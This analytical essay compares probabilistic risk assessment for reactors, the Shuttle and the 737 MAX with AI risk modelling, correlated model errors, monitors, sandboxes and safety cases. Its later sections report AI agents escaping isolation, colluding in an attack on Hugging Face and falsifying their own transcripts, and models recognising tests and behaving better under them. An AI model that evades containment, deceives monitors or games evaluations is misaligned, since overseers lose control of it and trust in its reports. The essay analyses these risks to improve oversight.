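*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) cites an official total of 15,247 reactor-years worldwide by the end of 2012. Adding about 430 for each year since gives roughly 21,000 by late 2026. No further core melt has been recorded since 2012.

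The number of accidents is harder to agree on. The three best-known are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Raju also counts two accidents at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989, but leaves out experimental reactors. The table uses the total of 21,000 reactor-years. Its last column gives the chance of at least as many accidents as were counted, assuming that accidents are independent and occur at the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years.

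| Accidents counted | Number | Average rate per reactor-year | Chance at one in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three best-known, Fukushima as one event | 3 | 1 in 7,000 | 9% |
| Three best-known, each melted reactor | 5 | 1 in 4,200 | 0.4% |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one event | 6 | 1 in 3,500 | 0.08% |
| Raju's list, each melted reactor | 8 | 1 in 2,600 | 0.001% |

Raju counts the three Fukushima meltdowns separately because the total of reactor-years also counts each reactor separately. That works for estimating how many cores will melt per reactor-year, but not for testing the study's estimate, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns and they were not independent. If Fukushima is one event, the result depends on how many of the smaller accidents are counted. At a rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, three events in 21,000 reactor-years would be mildly surprising, and six would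 be very surprising. One of the smaller accidents, at Saint-Laurent in 1969, melted only about 50 kilograms of fuel, a tiny fraction of what melted at Three Mile Island.

Pooling all designs is also questionable. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors, while Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent had graphite reactors of quite different kinds. American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be 22%, so the American record is compatible with the study. It is also compatible with much higher or lower rates, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000.

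Other researchers have counted different sets of accidents. SciTechDaily describes a calculation from the Max Planck Institute in Mainz that included Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors but not Three Mile Island, and arrived at one core melt in 3,625 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one in 3,704. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* ranked accidents by their cost in dollars and included more than three times as many events as studies based on the official severity scale, though most of these were not core melts. All the worldwide rates in the table exceed the NRC's goal for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

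The timing of accidents is weak evidence that reactors have become safer since the early ones. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, and only Fukushima has happened in the 17,000 since. If the accident rate had stayed constant, at least two of the three would still fall that early about one time in ten. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign of learning, depending on which list of accidents they used.

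Raju mainly criticized the much lower estimates for new designs, such as seven core-damage accidents in ten million reactor-years for the French EPR and five in ten million for Westinghouse's AP1000. He calculated that, given the accident record, the probability that the true rate is 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year or lower is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. He acknowledges that this figure depends on his model, but he found that the low estimates were still implausible when he allowed for steady improvement in safety. He has shown convincingly that past reactors as a group were far less safe than these estimates. The new designs are still untested, because the EPR and AP1000 have together run for fewer than 100 reactor-years, too few to exclude a rate as high as one accident in 33 reactor-years.

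### The tsunami missing from Fukushima's risk assessment

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off grid power to Fukushima Daiichi. The reactors shut down and the diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, whose defences were designed for a height of about 6 metres. Raju notes that the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 generators. It also flooded switchgear and batteries, so operators lost their pumps and most of their instruments.

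The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated the 6 metres from earthquakes in the historical record, which did not include a very large one off that part of the coast. The plant's PRA covered failures inside the plant but not tsunamis, so none of its event trees began with a flood that disabled several safeguards at several reactors at once.

Raju illustrates the error by giving each generator a one in ten chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 of 13 would be about 10⁻¹¹. No competent analyst would assume independence, and even the simple beta-factor model, with a β of 0.05, gives a 0.005 chance of losing all 13. But the plant records used to estimate β could not have shown how often the sea would come over the wall.

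Some evidence of the tsunami risk at Fukushima Daiichi existed before the 2011 accident. Geologists had found sand on the coast to the north that a great tsunami left in the year 869. If a flood that disables the plant comes once in a thousand years, such floods alone give a core-melt rate of about one in 1,000 a year, twenty times the Reactor Safety Study's figure for all causes combined. In 2002, a government panel of seismologists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the offshore trench. TEPCO's engineers used that warning in 2008 to calculate a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The company asked an engineering society to study the question and left the sea defences unchanged.

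### Two losses in 135 Shuttle flights

After the Challenger accident of January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, compared opinions within NASA about the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from roughly one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

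NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters. The chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is 39% if the risk of loss is one in 100 per flight, and about one in a million if the risk is one in 100,000.

The managers' figure did not come from PRA. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA instead ranked each possible failure by its worst effect, and calculated probabilities only for some individual failures. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a NASA paper, argues that this neglect of risk analysis led to an unnecessarily risky design. Quantitative studies also disagreed with one another. Benjamin and colleagues list one early analysis that gave one in 35 and another that gave between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Just after the accident, a study for NASA gave one in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although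 Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest PRA to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it put the risk for the first flight at one in 12. A newspaper report quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) attributed slightly different figures to NASA's analysis: one in nine for each of the first nine flights, one in ten for each of the next 16, and one in 90 by 2011. At those odds, NASA had only a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident, so either it was lucky or the figures are somewhat too high.

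Benjamin and colleagues then removed from the calculation what engineers had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown. A fivefold error is large, but the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of about 10,000.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after major events such as the two accidents. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, and more debris hit the shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues report that this raised the total risk by about 80%, and a piece of foam from the tank later destroyed Columbia. A limited PRA from around the time of the Freon change had estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 234.

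### Pilots in the 737 MAX safety assessment

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. The chance of a crash from a false reading is

P(crash) = P(false activation) × P(pilots fail to recover | false activation).

Engineers can estimate the first factor from sensor records. For the second, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing therefore classed a false activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one only once in a billion.

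The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions had not included the sensor failure that would set MCAS off. A failed sensor also triggers a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so real crews had to deal with several apparently unrelated problems at once.

A sensor fault set off MCAS on three flights. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The next day, another crew in the same aircraft counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before crashing, which killed all 189 people aboard. The US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. It assumed that only one crew in 100 would fail to recover, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019, an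 Ethiopian Airlines crew also lost control and 157 people died, which meant that two of the three crews had failed to recover.

### Whether completeness can be proved

The sociologist John Downer argues that nobody can prove a risk assessment complete, because engineers cannot know that their tests and models capture everything that matters. In his book *Rational Accidents*, he accepts that airliners are as reliable as their makers claim. He attributes their reliability to decades of service with slowly changing designs and to the lessons of many crashes. Reactor builders have far less experience with each design and cannot accept many accidents as a way to learn, so he sees no comparable basis for trusting their calculations.

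Lewis and colleagues did not expect completeness either, so the disagreement is about how much risk the models leave out. Taylor's committee listed common omissions, including sabotage, accidents that start while a reactor is shut down, and unforeseen human actions (errors of commission). Chernobyl was an example of the last, because its operators had disabled safety systems to run a test.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the real risk of a core melt at the time of the Reactor Safety Study was four to ten times the study's figure. They attributed the gap to two accidents outside the model, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. They counted only Fukushima as coming from a known risk, which gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's one in 20,000. If so, the calculation was about right for the scenarios it included. But the argument relies on a single accident, and it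 is hard to call the tsunami a known risk when the plant's own probabilistic risk assessment left it out.

Downer argues in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) that after an accident, experts can say that the plant was unusual, that its operators broke the rules, or that engineers have since fixed the problem. Any of these may be true. Chernobyl, for example, was a different kind of reactor. But if analysts exclude every accident for reasons like these, no accident record could count against their method.

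### Unforeseen interactions and accidents without failures

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) partly in response to Three Mile Island. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in tightly coupled systems, where trouble spreads before anyone can stop it, if the parts also interact in ways that designers do not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Extra safety devices can add more of these interactions. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added as a precaution came loose, blocked coolant and caused some fuel to melt.

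Lewis and colleagues had considered a similar objection. They replied that Rasmussen's team had found some important combinations of failures that spanned several event trees, and that the method allows analysts to draw a tree for such a combination once they have thought of it. Perrow argues that in some systems nobody will think of the important combinations in time.

Rocket launches give some idea of how quickly engineers discover unforeseen interactions. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed. Benjamin and colleagues found that the failure probability of a new launcher typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed each unexpected cause. Such interactions therefore become rarer with experience, but rocket makers got that experience from dozens of failures.

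Nancy Leveson, who ran the 27-version software experiment with Knight, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents often happen when every component works as specified. Benjamin and colleagues describe one such accident, the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, which happened because one organisation worked in metric units and another in imperial units. The software on each side did what its programmers intended. A fault tree built from component failures has no basic event for this mistake, and testing each program alone would not have revealed it.

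Leveson's alternative is to examine every control action in a system and ask when it would be unsafe. For the 737 MAX, one unsafe action would be MCAS pushing the nose down when the wing is at a normal angle. Engineers get a list of dangerous situations and design requirements to prevent them, but no probabilities. They can add those situations to a fault tree, but they will rarely have data on how often each occurs.

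### Rankings, near misses and margins

Practitioners mostly defend PRA as a way to find weaknesses, even if its estimates of total risk are uncertain. At Surry, Rasmussen's team found that if certain valves failed, high-pressure coolant could burst into a low-pressure emergency system. The core might then overheat and release radioactivity outside the containment building. Taylor's committee credits later assessments with better flood protection, more reliable pump seals and extra backup for the water supply to steam generators. German and Swedish plants also changed their designs.

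They also point out that plants do not rely on the calculation alone. The containment at Three Mile Island held most of the radioactivity, although nobody had modelled the confusion in the control room. A strong building can protect against scenarios that are missing from the analysis. But this depends on the layers of protection failing independently, and at Fukushima the loss of power that stopped the cooling also led the containments to fail.

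Analysts can use near misses to check their models without waiting for a disaster. Suppose the imaginary plant with two pumps loses its normal cooling while pump A is out for repair, and pump B starts successfully. The analysts treat the loss of cooling and pump A's outage as certain, then calculate the probability that the fuel would have melted. This is the chance that pump B or the power supply would also have failed, about 0.003.

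*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes an NRC study that screened 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 near misses or accidents, 52 of them significant. The industry analysed the same 52 and estimated much lower risks. Its estimate for the Browns Ferry fire was less than 1% of the NRC's. Its estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten most serious events and 12.7% for ten serious violations since 2000.

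Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, concluded that the gap had barely narrowed. But the older average includes Three Mile Island, where both sides put the risk at 100%. The other nine events must have averaged about 2%, so the gap shrank from about fiftyfold to eightfold. Lochbaum also chose violations that the NRC had rated as serious, which favours cases where the agency's estimate was high. Even so, two expert groups' estimates of the same event often differed severalfold, and neither group could check its answer directly.

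Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks that the model leaves out. For a new system with unfamiliar technology, built under time pressure by an organisation that gives cost or schedule at least as much weight as safety, they would add four times the calculated risk. For one developed in an extreme hurry, they would add as much as nine times. They would add nothing once a system has operated at least 125 times and its failure rate has levelled off. These multipliers come mostly from rockets and the Shuttle, which failed often enough for engineers to measure the gap between calculated and actual risk. They may be far too small for a system with a calculated risk of 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues pointed out that, for such tiny figures, the chance of a mistake in the model can matter far more than the result.

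## What the method requires and what trained neural networks lack

The largest errors at Fukushima and in the 737 MAX assessment came from false assumptions, so applying the same methods to a neural network has to start with what they assume. The table lists seven preconditions.

| What the method needs | Reactors and aircraft | A trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with stable functions, and failure data that carry over between systems | A pump does the same job in every plant, and decades of records show how often it fails | A single weight has no job of its own, and retraining changes it |
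| A known rule for how part failures combine | AND and OR gates, or equations for stress | Exact arithmetic, but it combines numbers rather than failures |
| Dependences that analysts can find and bound | Shared power supplies, rooms and crews | Copies share every weight, and different models often make the same mistakes |
| A failure that analysts can define in advance | Melted fuel, a broken wing | Harm that depends on who uses the output and how |
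| A bounded operating envelope | Limits on speed, load and temperature | Almost any text, image or series of actions |
| Laws that still hold outside the tests | Fracture mechanics, heat transfer | Trends in average performance |
| Hazards that do not search for gaps in the safeguards | Corrosion, gusts, earthquakes | Attackers, and possibly the system itself |

Reactors and aircraft don't fully meet all seven requirements. Failures with shared causes have surprised plant designers, and saboteurs search for gaps. Engineers can usually treat these problems as exceptions, with fixes such as adding a common-cause event to the fault tree or posting guards, but in a large language model, a network that produces text, they are normal.

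### Exact arithmetic without parts

In some respects a network is easier to study than a reactor. Each unit in a simple network computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are activations from the layer before, the w's are weights and b is one more learned number. The developer has a copy of every weight and can record every activation. The developer can also run the same input a thousand times, or change one weight to see what happens. Nobody can measure the stress at every point in a reactor vessel, or rerun the Fukushima accident with a higher sea wall. Weights don't corrode or wear out either.

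Treating a network's weights as the parts and its arithmetic as the rule that combines them doesn't meet the first two preconditions, because a weight isn't a part in the sense that a pump is. A tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b will multiply by six if a = 2 and b = 3, if a = 6 and b = 1, or if a = −2 and b = −3. Neither weight has a correct value on its own, so it makes no sense to ask how often a fails. Large networks have much more of this freedom. Two training runs can produce similar behaviour from completely different weights, so an engineer learns nothing about a weight in one network from the weight in the same position in another.

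*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes current models as "grown" from data and computing power, so developers lack the blueprint that the builders of a power plant start with. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) makes a similar comparison with an electricity grid. Analysts can divide a grid into generators, lines and transformers, find out how often each one fails, and use the wiring diagram to calculate how likely the whole grid is to fail. Wisakanto and colleagues think modern neural networks are not well suited to this kind of analysis, despite the efforts of interpretability researchers.

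They also compare AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. That overstates the problem for a model whose weights stay fixed between updates, but the updates still make failure records hard to use. Nuclear analysts can pool many years of pump records, while AI developers replace or retrain their leading models within months. A failure record for one version may be out of date before it is long enough to use.

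### From numbers to harm

Knowing the arithmetic would still be enough if it gave the probability of failure directly. For the metal bracket, engineers could write the condition for failure as strength minus stress, both in megapascals. The corresponding expression for a network is

P(failure) = Σₓ P(x) F(x),

where x runs over every possible input, P(x) is how often that input occurs in use, and F(x) is 1 if the network's response does harm and 0 if it doesn't. The arithmetic gives the response to any particular x. It doesn't give P(x), which depends on the users, or F(x), because the harm happens outside the network.

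Even with both, the sum has too many terms to compute. There are about 10⁴⁷ ten-word inputs alone. A tester can run the network on a sample of them, but that is outcome sampling, so the 3/N bound still applies even if the tester knows the exact arithmetic of each run. A better estimate needs a theory that covers many inputs at once.

Metal presents the same difficulty. Its atoms obey well-known laws, but nobody predicts the life of a fuselage panel by tracking them. The Paris law instead predicts crack growth from stress and crack length, and it applies across a huge number of atomic arrangements. Neural networks may have summary quantities like stress and crack length, and interpretability researchers are looking for them.

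Such quantities would also have to combine in a manageable way. Fault trees normally assume that breaking more parts never makes a system safer. Suppose a unit in a network receives +3 from one source and −3 from another, and switches on when the total exceeds 1. It is off when both sources work, on if only the second fails, and off again if both fail. Analysts can represent this with NOT gates, but a real unit may add up thousands of graded contributions, and the list of combinations that matter would be too long for anyone to check.

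### Defining a failure and its limits

Melting of reactor fuel is a clearly defined failure. AI developers have published thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) complain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to weapon makers have no number attached. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is more precise. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage.

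An investigator could apply that definition after an event, but an engineer would struggle to apply it to a network beforehand. Suppose a model writes a program that finds flaws in a company's software. The company's security staff could use the program to repair the flaws, and a criminal could use it to break in. The model's input and output may be identical in both cases, so F depends on more than x. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves.

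Developers can reduce the problem by restricting the conditions in which a network operates. A network that inspects bottles on one production line, under fixed lighting, sees a narrow range of images, so ordinary testing may be enough. The inputs to a general-purpose model are not limited in this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, tried by employees, that could work on a problem for long periods. This gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures and then restored limited use. This approach is sensible when people can survive the failures, but it is the same cycle of testing and repair whose limits Littlewood described.

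Engineers depend on laws to predict behavior outside the tested range. Neural networks do follow some regularities. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its size, data and computing power grow, with some trends holding across more than seven powers of ten. But these laws describe average error, and a model could gain or lose a dangerous response to one input in ten million without visibly changing that average.

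### Hazards that search

Attackers undermine the use of fixed failure probabilities because, unlike wind acting on a structure, they search for weak points. Suppose a safeguard lets through one harmful request in 10,000 when testers word the requests at random. An attacker who tries 10,000 random wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. Reusing that wording raises the safeguard's failure probability against that attacker from 0.0001 to nearly one until the developer blocks it, even though the network hasn't changed.

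The system itself may also respond to the safeguards. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues raised the concern that some models recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will not represent its behaviour in use. Failures can also arise from interaction between models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report, describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through a shared software store, and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that had grown out of their joint projects.

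### Different models, similar mistakes

Copies of one model share its faults, so a developer who wants redundancy can use models from different companies, hoping that they fail on different inputs. In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how much the failures of such models overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models on two collections of multiple-choice results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection and 60% in the other, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both missed. Calculating a beta factor would also require the chance that the second model errs when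 the first does, which these percentages don't include because they cover only questions that both models missed.

A vote among models shows the effect of shared errors more directly. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right on 99.6% of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so an attractive wrong answer could easily win the vote.

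The same problem arises when models give numbers. If their errors are equally large and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging M models reduces the variance of the error to

(1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

of its value for one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models from different developers on 568 forecasting questions. At that correlation, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 1.3. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be worth 2.1. The contrast may be exaggerated. A forecasting error is the forecast minus what happened, so chance events that nobody could have predicted push everyone's errors in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, and the share of such events may have been different there.

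*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of hard-to-find quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a mean correlation of 0.83 between models, though a few questions with extreme answers inflated that figure, and other ways of calculating it gave 0.60 to 0.69. Pooling all 15 models would have shrunk the bias by a factor of 3.87 if their biases had been independent, but on two of the question sets it shrank by factors of only 1.00 and 1.04. Errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than between them, so using models from several companies would not have helped much. Similar training text or something about the questions could explain the shared error. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of it, because removing the suspect items changed it by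 only about 5%.

All these measurements concern ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. Nobody has comparable data on rare dangerous actions, where failures could be more correlated or less. A monitor also has a different task from the agent it watches, and may fail on different inputs. But if their failures are positively correlated, assuming independence understates the risk. Suppose an agent misbehaves on one task in 1,000 and a monitor misses 1% of bad actions in tests. If the failures are independent, one task in 100,000 has an undetected failure. If the monitor fails on enough of the same inputs as the agent to miss half of the real cases, the rate is one in 2,000, or fifty times higher.

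### Risk assessment from outside the network

Several groups have built risk models for AI without examining the network's internals. Wisakanto and colleagues start from a list of the system's aspects instead of its components. These aspects include its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to possible harms, and from harms back to the aspects that would make them possible. They then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, write down their reasons, and combine the results in a report card.

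The bands are typically a power of ten wide, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure with two decimal places but also shows how weak the estimates are. If a path has three steps and each probability could lie anywhere within a tenfold band, the product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold one. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, on the PRA for AI project's own website, lists subjective probabilities, unforeseen risks and rapid obsolescence among the method's weaknesses. It also includes a warning that predefined categories may narrow what assessors think of. The list of aspects is probably most useful for prompting scenarios that a team would otherwise miss, though it cannot prove that the set is complete.

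SaferAI, the research organisation where Touzet works, has gone further towards numbers. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, present nine models of cyberattacks. Each one divides an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In simplified form,

annual harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × p₁p₂…pₖ × harm per successful attack,

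where p₁ to pₖ are the chances of completing each step. AI can raise any of these factors. Jackson and colleagues describe how SaferAI's analysts estimate the change. They first set a baseline from historical data. They then show experts an AI model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ask how much a model with that score would help. A computer fits a distribution to the answers and combines all the steps by Monte Carlo sampling.

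The benchmark score is measured, and so is part of the baseline, but experts have to judge how a test score relates to the success of a real attack, and the result is sensitive to their judgment. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. If experts believe that AI raises each step to 60%, the total becomes 7.8%, or two and a half times as much. A modest overestimate at every step would have the same effect. Because qualified people are scarce, language models stand in for some of the experts in these exercises. Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to estimate the risk from AI with the same kind of system.

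SaferAI's cyber models represent the network by its test scores, much as NASA's analysts treat software as a single basic event. This may be adequate for misuse, where the danger is that the network does what a criminal asks, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the network will take actions that nobody requested.

### Dependence in Bayesian networks

Jackson and a partly different group of colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks for cyber risk. These are diagrams of causes and effects and are unrelated to neural networks. For each event, a table gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. Unlike a simple product of probabilities, such a diagram can include a cause that affects many steps.

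An AI model's general skill is an obvious example of a shared cause. Suppose a model is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and each of the five attack steps succeeds 80% of the time if it is skilled and 20% of the time if it is not. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the whole attack now succeeds 16.4% of the time, compared with 3.1% if the steps were independent. This increase is larger than the one from raising every step's success rate by ten percentage points.

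A Bayesian network requires analysts to make more judgments. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and for AI risks there is little data to fill it. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to modeling attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Analysts can work around this by adding time steps, but then they need even more numbers.

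### The source of a single number

A risk model posted as a preprint in June 2026 combines a fault tree with an event tree to estimate the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. On one of the model's six paths, an AI repeatedly improves itself, with a probability of 0.15, and gets past three barriers that fail with probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.45. Multiplying these four numbers gives the path a probability of about 1.6%.

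The 0.6 is the chance that a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, fails to contain the AI. The appendix bases it on a game in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI in a box and tried to persuade a person playing the guard to let him out. He succeeded many times, but not every time. The appendix says the range of 0.5 to 0.7 used in the calculation is an inference that no source states. The number therefore reflects how people behaved in a role-playing game that involved no sandbox or AI model. The preprint describes its inputs as subjective.

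The narrow range around 12.8% can therefore mislead. The program drew each input independently, so high and low values mostly cancelled out. It also assumed that the barriers fail independently. If the barriers on each path were instead as dependent as their probabilities allow, all of them would fail whenever the most reliable one did, and the same inputs would give about 38%, far outside the stated range. Nothing in the appendix shows which assumption about the barriers is closer to the truth.

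### Safety cases for training

Another approach is to argue for safety without necessarily calculating a probability. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A risk estimate can be one piece of evidence in such an argument. Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case can't replace a risk estimate, since it isn't meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely each is.

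On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed practices for making training safer, and presented safety cases as the goal. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it has three pillars: avoiding rewarding models for cheating, containing them in sandboxes that developers repeatedly attack to find gaps, and monitoring training live with a system that can pause a run automatically. OpenAI also recommends that developers store agents' records where nobody can alter them, track whether models recognise tests, and stop work if that recognition exceeds set limits.

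OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability adds complexity. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. The company also trained its most advanced models without live internet access and no longer relied on sandboxing alone.

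These layers may not fail independently, because a model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be skilled enough to mislead a monitor. METR found signs of this in July, when some of the agents that had bypassed their isolation also falsified small parts of their own transcripts. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the containment to look for holes. This is a demanding test, but it can miss holes that a later model would find. To estimate how likely all the layers are to fail together, OpenAI would need to know how often each layer fails when the others have failed, for models more capable than those it has tested.

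### Problems without agreed solutions

Jackson and colleagues collected the main gaps after their workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control.

One gap is that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent. This is hard to defend because a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. But including correlations means estimating them, and a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. The extra uncertainty can outweigh the benefit, which the participants saw as a reason to keep models small.

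The method also requires a complete set of scenarios, but any AI risk model covers only a small selection, and there is no agreed test of when the selection is large enough. Participants therefore suggested that many current estimates are best read as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two safeguards, but it is of little use to a regulator who wants to know that the risk is below a limit. Most models also describe the risk at one moment, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

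Benchmarks measure performance only under controlled conditions, and incident reports rarely record what an AI system contributed. As more attackers routinely use AI, analysts will also lose their baseline of attacks carried out without it. Experts can fill these gaps only if they understand both the field and current AI, and few do. Trials that used language models instead of experts have produced coherent answers, but nobody has shown that the models' probability estimates are accurate.

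Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Agreement would raise confidence, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter. But two risk models that draw on the same benchmarks and the same few experts can agree because they share a mistake, as separately written versions of a program can in N-version programming. Agreement about which safeguard helps most may be more reliable than agreement about total risk, as it was for the Reactor Safety Study.

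Validation is the hardest requirement to meet. Analysts can't compare an estimate of catastrophic harm with outcomes, because the purpose of the estimate is to prevent those outcomes. They can vary the inputs to see whether the ranking of risks stays the same, but a stable ranking shows only that the risk model is consistent, and a consistent model can still omit a scenario. Jackson and colleagues see more promise in checking the model one piece at a time. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novice hackers a task with an AI model's help and measure how much that help improves their performance. Analysts can use the result to test an expert's estimate for one step of an attack before they update the risk model.

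Uplift studies could help estimate how likely the human steps in an attack are to succeed, much as pump and valve records provided failure rates for the Reactor Safety Study. To make similar estimates for failures that begin inside the network, analysts would first have to find parts of it that they could test.

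## Interpretability as a source of components and causal structure

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. To supply what a fault tree needs, researchers would have to find units that do the same job wherever they appear and show how those units combine to cause an output. They would also have to measure how much of the behaviour their account leaves out. Individual neurons are poor candidates for these units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

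Suppose two neurons have to represent French, medicine and computer code. The network can represent French with the activations (1, 0), medicine with (−0.5, 0.87) and code with (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron stands for a single concept, but later layers can still compute which concept is present, as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If all three occur with equal strength, the activations add up to (0, 0), the same as when none are present.

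### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo superposition. It describes the activations x at one point in the network as a weighted sum,

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + ε.

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the error that remains after the features are added up with b. A sparse autoencoder learns the features by minimising the squared error plus a penalty for using many features at once. A heavier penalty leaves fewer active features for people to interpret, but increases the error. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

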